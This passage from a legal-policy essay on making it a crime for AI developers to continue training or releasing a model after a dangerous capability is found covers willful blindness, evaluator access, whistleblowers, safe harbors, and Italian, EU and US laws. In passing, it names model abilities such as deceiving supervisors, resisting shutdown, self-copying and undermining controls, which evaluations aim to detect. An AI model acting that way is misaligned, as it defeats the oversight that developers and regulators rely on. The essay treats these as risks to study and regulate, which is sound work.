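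This follows from the numbers above. If a dangerous model would cause harm of *H*, leaving it untested costs the public 0.1*H* on average, while testing costs 12. Testing is therefore worthwhile for society when *H* exceeds 120. A company that must pay for all the harm will test above the same threshold, but a company that pays for none of it will never test.

Under a negligence rule, ignorance is a good defense if the court asks only whether the company behaved reasonably given what it knew, but ignorance can itself be the fault if the court also asks whether the company should have found out more. An offense that applies only after a dangerous capability is found protects companies even more than the narrower negligence test, because a developer that never looked is innocent even if not looking was unreasonable.

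Strict liability cannot replace the offense, because it works by making the company pay after the harm, and a company cannot fully pay for harm that exceeds its wealth. But even partial liability gives developers some reason to look for dangers, so a legislature that creates a post-finding offense should also keep civil claims and should not let developers defend against them by saying they had no finding.

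### Do people really avoid finding out?

In laboratory experiments, many people avoid learning whether their choices hurt others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking the $6 left another person with $1, while taking the $5 gave that person $5 too. When participants could see this, 74% took the $5. In another version, they did not know whether taking the $6 would hurt the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click. Among all participants in this version whose payoffs were in fact the same as in the first, only 38% took the $5.

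*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a review that pooled experiments of this kind with more than 6,000 participants, found that 40% avoided the information. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, without lawyers or regulators, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a company would cancel a test. But it does suggest that people don't have to be unusually wicked to prefer not to know.

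Chemical regulation offers evidence of how companies respond to this incentive. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains information showing a substantial risk from one of its chemicals has to report it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Act did not generally require companies to look for that information for chemicals already on sale. The EPA's *Chemical Hazard Data Availability Study* (1998) looked for published results from six basic kinds of test on nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts. It found a full set for 7% of them and no results for 43%.

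That pattern fits the incentive model, but it doesn't prove that companies were avoiding bad news. Tests are expensive, nobody had ordered most of them, and some results may have existed without being public. The law also made it hard for the EPA to require a test, because the agency generally needed evidence that the chemical might be risky or that large amounts of it reached people or the environment. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began.

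Other companies had found risks and not reported them. In 1991, the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files and handed over risk information they should already have reported, and they produced more than 10,000 documents. In 2005, DuPont settled claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The company agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. A duty to test would not have exposed results that companies already had, so an AI statute needs to prohibit concealing results as well as avoiding tests.

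### The car from Tijuana and the copied fryer

Courts have long dealt with willful blindness, in which a defendant suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. Some legal systems treat this as knowledge.

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Tijuana offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car to the United States. Jewell noticed an empty space behind the trunk but did not investigate. Border officers found 110 pounds of marijuana there. The trial judge told the jury it could convict Jewell even if he did not know about the drugs, provided his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. Judge Anthony Kennedy dissented, partly because the instruction did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs.

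The requirement Kennedy said was missing is now the rule. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a company called Pentalpha had bought a deep fryer in Hong Kong and copied almost everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that it had copied another company's product. The lawyer missed the U.S. patent held by SEB, which made the original fryer, and Pentalpha went on to sell the copies to American companies.

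The U.S. Supreme Court held that Pentalpha could be liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent. Willful blindness requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough. The case was civil, but the Court drew the test from criminal law. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that willful blindness is not knowledge.

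If a lead scientist told the executive that the unfinished model could almost certainly design a dangerous virus, the executive would meet both requirements by canceling the test scheduled for day 40. A developer that hired an outside evaluator and supplied a weaker version of the model would be treating the evaluator much as Pentalpha treated its lawyer.

### Who escapes the doctrine

The company in the incentive model would escape a finding of willful blindness, because it believes there is only a 10% chance of danger. At 40%, testing is much less attractive, with expected earnings of 58 against 100 for not testing, yet 40% is still hard to call a "high probability". Willful blindness therefore covers people who are nearly sure of the danger, but leaves out many others who already have strong reasons to avoid testing.

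A weak test is an even better defense than no test, because a defendant who ran one appears to have been checking whether the model was dangerous. To prove that the test was weak on purpose, prosecutors would need evidence such as a message asking for an evaluation that was unlikely to reveal a dangerous capability. Without it, a short test with poor prompts looks the same as an honest test on a small budget.

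The doctrine is also hard to apply when results don't reach executives. An executive who tells staff "never send me a positive biology result" has taken a deliberate step. But a manager may withhold bad news without being asked, and the executive may suspect nothing. The earlier proposals to make withholding a positive result an offense, and to require its delivery within 24 hours, handle that case better because they don't depend on the executive's state of mind.

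American hazardous-waste law has a more cautious rule. Section 6928 of title 42 of the US Code sets a prison term of up to 15 years for knowingly putting others in imminent danger of death or serious injury by mishandling hazardous waste. Individuals are responsible only for what they actually knew or believed, and prosecutors cannot attribute someone else's knowledge to them. But prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence of what the defendant knew, including evidence that the defendant took "affirmative steps to shield himself from relevant information".

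Under this clause, a jury may treat shielding as evidence of knowledge, but not as a substitute for it. The jury may reason that people rarely avoid a report unless they have guessed what it contains. This is fairer than treating every avoided test as if it had found a dangerous capability. An AI statute could copy the clause almost word for word, but it still would not cover a company that never suspected anything.

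The legislature could also make it a separate offense to cancel, weaken or redirect a test *in order to avoid* finding a dangerous capability. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, but not that the person thought the capability was likely. Purpose would be hard to prove because an executive can nearly always point to a budget or a deadline as the reason.

### A duty to test

A separate duty to test avoids most of these arguments about motive. The developer must run specified evaluations at specified times, and skipping one is a violation regardless of what anyone believed. In the incentive model, a fine above 40 makes testing the profitable choice when officials catch 30% of offenders.

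The schedule should include tests during training and before internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The authority should also be able to order extra tests without first proving that a model is dangerous. Otherwise it would need test results before it could order the tests that produce them. The EPA often had this problem until Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016.

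Companies can satisfy a duty to test by testing badly. Suppose a developer can choose a careless evaluation that costs 0.5 and detects only one dangerous model in ten. The developer would have to abandon a model only 1% of the time and would expect to earn 98.5, compared with 88 with the good test. If the law required only "an evaluation", the developer would therefore choose the careless one.

Poor tests can result from limited time rather than bad motives. METR had little time to examine OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before their release in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR thought the models would probably have scored higher with more effort to draw out their abilities. OpenAI denied compromising safety for speed.

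A statute can set minimum conditions for testing, such as the time available, the tools the model may use and access to a version without safeguards, but regulations that list these conditions will go out of date quickly. The authority could instead measure the testers' skill. It might secretly train a model to have a harmless ability that resembles the dangerous one, give it to the company's test team, and see whether they find it. A team that missed the planted ability would have to improve its methods before anyone relied on its negative results. Even a team that found it might miss a real dangerous ability, which could be harder to draw out.

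### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a weak test than developers do, and they have caught weak reasoning in a developer's own report. METR (2026) reviewed the part about models automating AI research in a February 2026 Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

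Outside testers have mostly needed developers' consent to get access to models. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. The contract extracts OpenAI published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered to pay assessors but said that payment never depended on their results.

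Evaluators got more access in the autumn of 2026. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions but could require some redactions.

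METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report from its work at the company, shows how much that power matters. METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

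Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

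The access still revealed something the public could not have learned from Anthropic. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company was less sure and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. If a statute had set a threshold at two, the difference between the public and private versions would have been a prosecutor's best evidence.

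Members of the British Parliament have not been able to see the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a reason to withhold material from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee.

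A criminal statute should use Byrne's distinction. A company can have good reasons to hide technical details from competitors, but it has much weaker reasons to hide them from a public authority that can keep them confidential. Evaluators should therefore have to send any evidence of a listed capability directly to the authority, without redactions, before they negotiate over what to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but researchers told NPR that the pilot program fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of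 work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Each of the four assessors also has a limited assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Nobody in the pilot has the general task of checking whether OpenAI's models have the dangerous capabilities a statute might list.

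The rules on talking to staff would cause the most trouble for an offense of continuing after a dangerous finding. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An engineer who knows that a manager concealed a positive test would want to speak to an evaluator without the company listening.

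The terms are still better than those of 2025. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Outside evaluation can fail because the evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), experts complained that developers choose their own reviewers. Reuters also reported that the companies were discussing whether to have their employees observe the evaluators, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An evaluator that has committed most of its staff to one developer has a strong reason to keep that developer's goodwill. The legislature should have the public authority choose the evaluators, or at least approve them, and pay them with fees collected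 from developers.

### Records and whistleblowers

Running a test leaves records, and the law could ensure that a decision not to run one does too. It could require developers to register each planned evaluation in advance and record who canceled or changed it and why. In *Global-Tech*, evidence that Pentalpha had hidden the copying from its lawyer helped prove its state of mind. A signed entry reading "virology test canceled, launch date" could help prove an AI executive's state of mind in the same way.

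People who expect prosecutors to read their records write less down. They discuss worrying results by telephone or refer to them vaguely in writing, for example as "the issue from Tuesday". The law should therefore rely as much as possible on records that software makes automatically, such as logs of which model answered which test questions and when. But these logs will not cover in-person conversations or tests that nobody planned.

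Whistleblowers can fill some of those gaps, because they know what the records leave out. The law should protect employees who report that the company canceled or weakened a test, even if no one knows what the test would have shown. If it protected them only after a finding, they could not safely report that the company was avoiding one. It should also let them give confidential test data to the authority, even if a contract forbids it.

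Legal protection doesn't stop an employer from guessing who reported it. Perhaps only five people at a company know about a particular biology test, and the one who reports it may never get another job in a small industry. Rewards could compensate for that risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. But if an AI company were fined for each day of an illegal training run, a reward linked to the size of the fine would grow the longer an employee waited to report it. A reward that starts at a fixed amount and shrinks with delay would be safer.

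### Fining companies that should have looked

A negligence rule covers a company that did not suspect a dangerous capability but should have. It also covers a company that tests carelessly, since running an evaluation that any competent developer would reject is itself negligent.

Courts have no settled standard of careful AI testing, and an industry may adopt a low one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new devices. A judge could likewise find that all the leading AI developers tested too little.

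Hand later suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. With the numbers above, the burden is 12 and the expected harm is 0.1*H*, so failing to test is negligent when the harm would exceed 120. Shavell's strict liability makes testing worthwhile at the same point. A real judge would have to guess all three numbers after something had gone wrong, when the danger looks much more obvious than it did beforehand.

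The risk of judging people in hindsight is a good reason to limit this tier to fines on companies. An engineer who reasonably believed that a small model could not do virology should not go to prison because that belief turned out to be wrong. But if the maximum fine is lower than the profit from an early release, a developer can treat it as a cost of doing business, so the fine should rise with the model's revenue.

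### Safe harbors for prompt reporting

The duties above discourage companies from staying ignorant, and a safe harbor gives them a further reason to look by protecting those that find something and report it. The best-known American example is the EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000.

Under the policy, a company that finds its own violation generally has to disclose it within 21 days and correct it within 60. The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has, or may have, occurred. If the company meets all the conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation. A company that did not find the violation through a systematic audit can still get that part reduced by 75%. The EPA can still recover the money that the company saved by breaking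 the law. It generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies, though individuals can still be prosecuted.

Two of the conditions would make a direct copy of the policy almost useless for AI. First, the company must have found the problem voluntarily, not through monitoring the law already required, so a developer would lose the protection whenever a required test revealed a dangerous capability. Second, the policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and a prosecutor could argue that most listed capabilities belong in that category.

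An AI safe harbor should protect the results of required tests. It should cover mistakes the finding reveals, such as a poor earlier evaluation or a few days' delay in telling the executive, but not further training or release of the model after the finding. Protecting those acts would legalize the conduct the offense exists to punish.

Research on the EPA's policy gives mixed support. Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities eligible for the policy were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Inspections and leniency seem to work better together than separately, but regulators choose which facilities to inspect, so inspected facilities may have differed from the others in other ways.

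Pfaff and Sanchirico were less impressed in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). They compared violations that companies had disclosed with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. Under an AI safe harbor, the authority might likewise receive hundreds of prompt reports about late forms and borderline scores but none about the model that a company most wants to sell.

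Leniency does not reduce the commercial loss from a positive result. In the incentive model, a company that would lose its whole AI model still expects only 88 from testing, however leniently the authority treats it. Allowing a restricted release worth 70 raises this to 95. With the same 30% chance of detection, a fine above 17 for not testing is then enough to make testing the better financial choice. The authority could allow a restricted release only where restrictions contain the danger. If a model is too dangerous to use at all, the company will always have a strong financial reason not to test, and only the duty to test and its enforcement counter that reason.

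## How close existing laws and bills come

Since September 30, 2026, Italy has been able to imprison people who leave required safety measures out of certain AI systems, including during training. This is the closest enacted crime to the specimen statute, but it applies whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability. European Union rules come closer to covering the conduct that statute targets, because companies that sign a code of practice agree not to proceed while a model's risk is unacceptable, but the penalty is a fine.

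| | Who is covered | Trigger | Mental element | Conduct | Danger or harm needed? | Main penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen statute | Large developers and people with authority there | A finding | Knowledge of the finding | Continuing, or omitting a required step | No | Prison | Invented |
| Italy, article 437-bis | Anyone responsible for the required measures | A missing safety or oversight measure | Intent; the June draft added gross negligence | Omitting the measure | Danger | 1–5 years in prison; 2–8 if State security is at risk | In force |
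| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or entity | A system that meets the definition | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Developing or deploying it | No | 20 years in prison | Proposed |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Risk that the provider judges unacceptable | Intent or negligence | Proceeding without making the risk acceptable | Risk | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Act in force; code voluntary |
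| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The developer's own published framework | None for most violations | Breaking the framework | No | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large frontier developers | The developer's own published framework | None for most violations | Breaking the framework | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
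| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of very large systems | Failure to take part in federal testing | None specified | Deploying anyway | No | At least $1 million a day | Proposed |

### Italy's article 437-bis

Legislative Decree 160/2026 added article 437-bis to Italy's Criminal Code. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the article makes it a crime to fail to adopt the technical safety measures or human oversight required for a high-risk AI system, if this endangers someone's life or safety, or public safety. The sentence is one to five years, or two to eight if the danger is to State security. The article covers design, training and production as well as placing a system on the market, according to Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi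 di Ia* (2026).

A second crime, unlawfully altering a high-risk system, carries two to six years, or three to ten if State security is at risk. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, describes this as a closing provision for danger from active manipulation of a system from outside. It could apply to someone who strips the safeguards from a hospital's diagnostic system, but would apply less clearly to someone who downloads a general-purpose model and retrains it at home.

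The new article follows article 437, which punishes people who deliberately remove or omit precautions against workplace accidents. Italian courts applied article 437 after a fire killed seven workers at ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Turin in December 2007. Managers had put off spending on fire safety because the plant was due to close. The courts convicted executives of deliberately omitting fire precautions, but Italy's highest court treated the deaths themselves as negligent homicide. A prosecutor can therefore prove that managers deliberately left out a safeguard without proving that they were willing to let anyone die.

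An AI case could work the same way. An executive who cancels a required shutdown system to save money has omitted it deliberately, even if the executive hopes nothing will go wrong. The prosecution would probably still have to show that the executive was aware of the danger, and an evaluation that found the dangerous capability would be good evidence of that.

But the crime does not require such a test, so a company cannot escape liability by canceling its evaluations, which is an advantage over the specimen statute. It also means that a company can continue after a positive result without committing the crime, as long as it has every required safeguard in place. That rule would be sensible if the required safeguards were good enough to contain any capability, but nobody has shown that they are.

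### What changed after the June draft

The government sent its draft to Parliament on June 24 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026) and gave final approval to a revised text on August 4. Some commentary on the crime describes a version that never became law.

For example, the draft Rinaldini describes set a penalty of one to five years for endangering an individual and two to eight for endangering the public or the State. NT+ Diritto reports that the published article puts danger to the public in the lower range and keeps the higher one only for danger to State security. Someone who exposes a city to an engineered virus would therefore face the same range as someone who endangers one patient, unless prosecutors could also show a threat to State security. This is an odd result for AI, where the worst capabilities threaten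 large numbers of people.

The draft also required the danger to be *concrete*, meaning that the court has to find that the omission actually put someone at risk in the particular case. For crimes of abstract danger, such as drunk driving, the legislature assumes that the conduct is dangerous, so nobody has to prove it. Accounts of the published article mention a resulting danger without using the word "concrete", but a court could easily still require concrete danger, since the danger must come from the omission.

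That requirement would be a serious obstacle in the invented case. Suppose the company lacks a required control on access to the model, and no outsider gets in before training ends on day 60. The missing control made theft easier, but prosecutors may be unable to identify anyone it endangered. The specimen statute would apply from day 43 because it depends on the finding and the decision to continue.

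Under the draft, a person could also commit the omission crime through gross negligence, with a reduced sentence. The government borrowed this threshold from a 2017 reform of medical liability, which protects doctors from prosecution for some lesser mistakes. Gross negligence would cover an executive who never noticed an obvious gap in the safeguards, whereas the specimen statute requires knowledge. Published accounts of the final article don't mention the gross negligence version, so it may not be law.

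In July, the Unione Camere Penali Italiane, Italy's association of criminal lawyers, objected in *Decreto attuativo della legge sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) that the words "professional use" might cover any professional who uses AI, including lawyers. According to Rinaldini, the government added a separate rule in August for professional users who intentionally fail to provide human oversight. This is better than treating users and developers alike, since a clinic that buys a diagnostic tool cannot redesign it.

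### Why a frontier model may fall outside the crime

Article 437-bis covers only "high-risk" systems, a term from article 6 of the EU's AI Act. They include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI intended for listed uses such as running critical infrastructure, screening job applicants or assisting judges. Rinaldini stresses that the classification depends on the particular system's purpose and use. Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for example when they have little influence on the final decision.

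None of these tests depends on whether the system could help someone build a biological weapon. The high-risk category can include a simple program that ranks job applicants and still leave out the most capable general-purpose model. The AI Act also distinguishes a *model* from a *system*, which is a model plus whatever else people need to use it, such as an interface. It regulates powerful general-purpose models in a separate chapter, under the label "systemic risk".

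On day 43 of the invented case, the company has an unfinished general-purpose model and no specific product. Unless the company is training the model for a listed use, the executive could let training continue without committing the Italian crime. If another business later built the model into software that controls a power station, that system could be high-risk. The duties would then fall mostly on that business, which may not know about the test on day 40.

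Another reason the Italian article covers less training than its wording suggests is that the AI Act mostly exempts research and development that takes place before a company puts a model or system on the market. Omitting a measure is a crime only if the measure was required, and it may be hard to identify measures that the law already required halfway through a training run. Prosecutors would have a better case after release, when more of the Act's duties clearly apply.

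Most frontier training happens outside Italy, but Italian courts can treat a crime as committed in Italy if part of the conduct or its result occurs there. A foreign company could therefore face prosecution if its omission endangered people in Milan, though it is arguable whether danger without injury counts as such a result.

### Fines on companies and the Italian critics

Italy can also punish the company. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* (2026) explains that a manager or employee must have committed the crime in the company's interest or to its advantage. For an omission, the advantage might be an earlier launch or money saved on safety checks. Hiring an outside supplier does not automatically protect the company.

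Under Italy's general rules on corporate liability, a company can be responsible for a crime even when nobody can identify who committed it. Rinaldini notes that this could matter a great deal for AI, because several teams and suppliers may share responsibility for a system. The rule also helps when knowledge is divided among several people, though a court must still conclude that someone committed the crime.

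The draft set the corporate fine at 600 to 1,000 "quotas". Italian law values a quota at roughly €258 to €1,549, so the fine would be between about €155,000 and €1.55 million, a negligible amount for a developer that earns billions. The draft's additional sanctions could hurt more, since a court could bar the company from public contracts, suspend its licenses or forbid it to advertise. The government deliberately left out a complete ban on doing business.

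Rinaldini approves of the narrow scope but fears that courts will interpret gross negligence too broadly. Even a careful developer may be unable to foresee how a complex system will behave, and technical standards change quickly. If judges treated every serious error as gross negligence, the crime would in practice impose strict liability, and the most cautious companies might be the first to leave the market. During the parliamentary review, critics also questioned how much protection the decree gave companies that already complied with the AI Act.

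The objection applies well to a crime that depends on a judge deciding later which measures were adequate. It is weaker against a post-finding offense, which specifies what to do after a warning. To cover frontier models, Italian legislators could keep the existing penalties, replace "high-risk system" with a list of capabilities, and require a written finding. They would also have to drop the requirement of danger, or many prosecutions would still fail.

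### A ban defined by capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, has the opposite strengths. It targets what a system can do, but its ban does not depend on a finding that the system has a dangerous capability. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways in their summary of the bill. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could "easily" be modified to do so. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

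The first definition could cover far more than its sponsors intend. "Human" performance might mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world, and current models already exceed most people at many cognitive tasks. As with OpenAI's laboratory test, whether a model meets the definition depends on which human baseline applies. Up to 20 years in prison is too severe a penalty when the law does not specify that baseline.

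The second definition is narrower, but no safe test could directly confirm that a model meets it. An evaluator might show that a model can find software flaws, deceive its supervisors and copy itself to other computers, but someone would still have to judge whether these abilities together would enable it to overthrow a government.

The phrase "easily be modified" rightly helps prevent a developer from escaping the ban by leaving out one small piece of software. But it also makes guilt depend on what other people might do to the model. A modification that takes a specialist team six months today may take an AI agent an afternoon next year, so an old model could become illegal without changing.

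Other parts of the proposal come closer to an offense for continuing after a dangerous capability is found. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities. It would supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. In the invented case, the agency could supervise the removal of the capability after the positive test on day 40, even though the model was far from superintelligent.

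It is less clear that refusing to remove the capability would be a crime. According to the summary, the prison term and the "corporate death penalty" apply to anyone who attempts to violate or get around the bill's pauses and prohibitions. That would cover a developer that kept training during the pause on advanced AI, but it might not cover one that finished a permitted model and ignored the agency's instructions. The bill should make that refusal a separate offense, and a refusal would also be much easier to prove than superintelligence.

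The pause would stop advanced development until the agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. This would prevent some hard cases, because there would be no training run for an executive to continue. The drawback is that companies would also have to stop work on models that nobody has found to be dangerous.

### Europe's rule on proceeding

The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closest to a legal duty to stop. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties.

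A company that signs the code's safety chapter defines levels of risk in advance, normally by what a model can do. It then tests the model, allows a margin for error and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may continue developing, using or selling the model only if it is. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. It may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market.

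The code covers most of the conduct in the invented case. On day 43, the company would have to compare the positive test result with its own risk levels. If it judged the risk unacceptable, the code would bar it from completing the remaining 17 days of training, using the model internally from day 90 or releasing it on day 120 until safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

The trigger is a conclusion that the remaining risk is unacceptable, the fourth of the conclusions distinguished earlier. A company can therefore find that its model has a weapons capability and still proceed with strong safeguards, which a flat ban would not allow. But the company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, with the same conflict of interest as in a signed determination.

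The code is also voluntary. A company that refuses to sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties, and signatories do not break the law merely by departing from the code. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, would have to establish a breach of the Act itself, and can then fine the company if the breach was intentional or negligent. Since August 2026 it has also been able to require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and to fine companies that do not comply.

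An EU fine of 3% would be €1.5 billion for a company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion, roughly a thousand times the maximum corporate fine in the Italian draft. The Italian draft is harsher on executives, however, since the EU rules include no prison sentences.

The two systems would be hard to combine, because executives would avoid writing that a risk is "unacceptable" if proceeding with it could lead to prison. A better combination would use the EU's assessment to decide whether a company may continue, and reserve prison for people who hide a positive test or defy a Commission order.

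### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives the developer more say over what triggers a penalty. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it considers the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. If the company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

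If the invented company promised in its framework to pause training after a positive biology test, continuing the run past day 43 would violate SB 53. If it promised only to "review" the result, it could discuss the result that afternoon and continue training. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, much as a finding requirement gives them a reason to run weak tests.

A company can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days afterward to publish a significant change and the reasons for it. The executive could remove the promise to pause on day 43, let training finish on day 60 and publish the new framework on day 73. The attorney general might argue that the company had misled the public in the meantime, since SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That argument could succeed, but a legislature could prevent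 the problem more simply by providing that no change takes effect until after it is published.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed, in June 2025, was stronger. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for development and testing. The attorney general could have sought $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

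That version would not have covered the hypothetical training run, but it might have prohibited the internal use on day 90 and the release on day 120. Like the Italian crime, it did not depend on the company finding a dangerous capability, so a company that skipped its tests could still have violated it if a court later concluded that the risk was unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment of March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept a stricter deadline than California for reporting incidents, but a developer that reports on time can generally continue training or deployment.

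California had already rejected a similar ban in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have prohibited the use or release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused on the size and cost of models and not on whether people used them in high-risk settings. But a law that relies on the setting, as Italy's crime does, can punish a careless developer of recruitment software and miss a model that could help start an epidemic.

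A 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, went further than either state. It proposed federal permits for the most advanced systems, emergency powers to stop dangerous work, and criminal penalties, but Congress did not adopt it.

### Testing without a duty to stop

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

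The program would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. The report would be close to ideal evidence for a post-finding offense, because an independent public body would have written it and the date the developer received it would be known. But the bill would not require the developer to act on the report. A company could cooperate fully, learn from the report that its model could help build a biological weapon, and immediately release the model without breaking this law.

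The bill provides for a finding, which the New York and California laws lack, but attaches no consequence to it. One more sentence could forbid deployment for a fixed period after an adverse report unless the department agreed. The Senate and Anthropic drafts discussed earlier would each create a power to block releases.

The department's testing would also come too late for the hypothetical training run, because the bill penalizes developers that *deploy* without taking part. A developer could arrange the tests just before release on day 120, but the department would need access around day 40 to affect the decision to continue training.

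### Failing to prevent the offense

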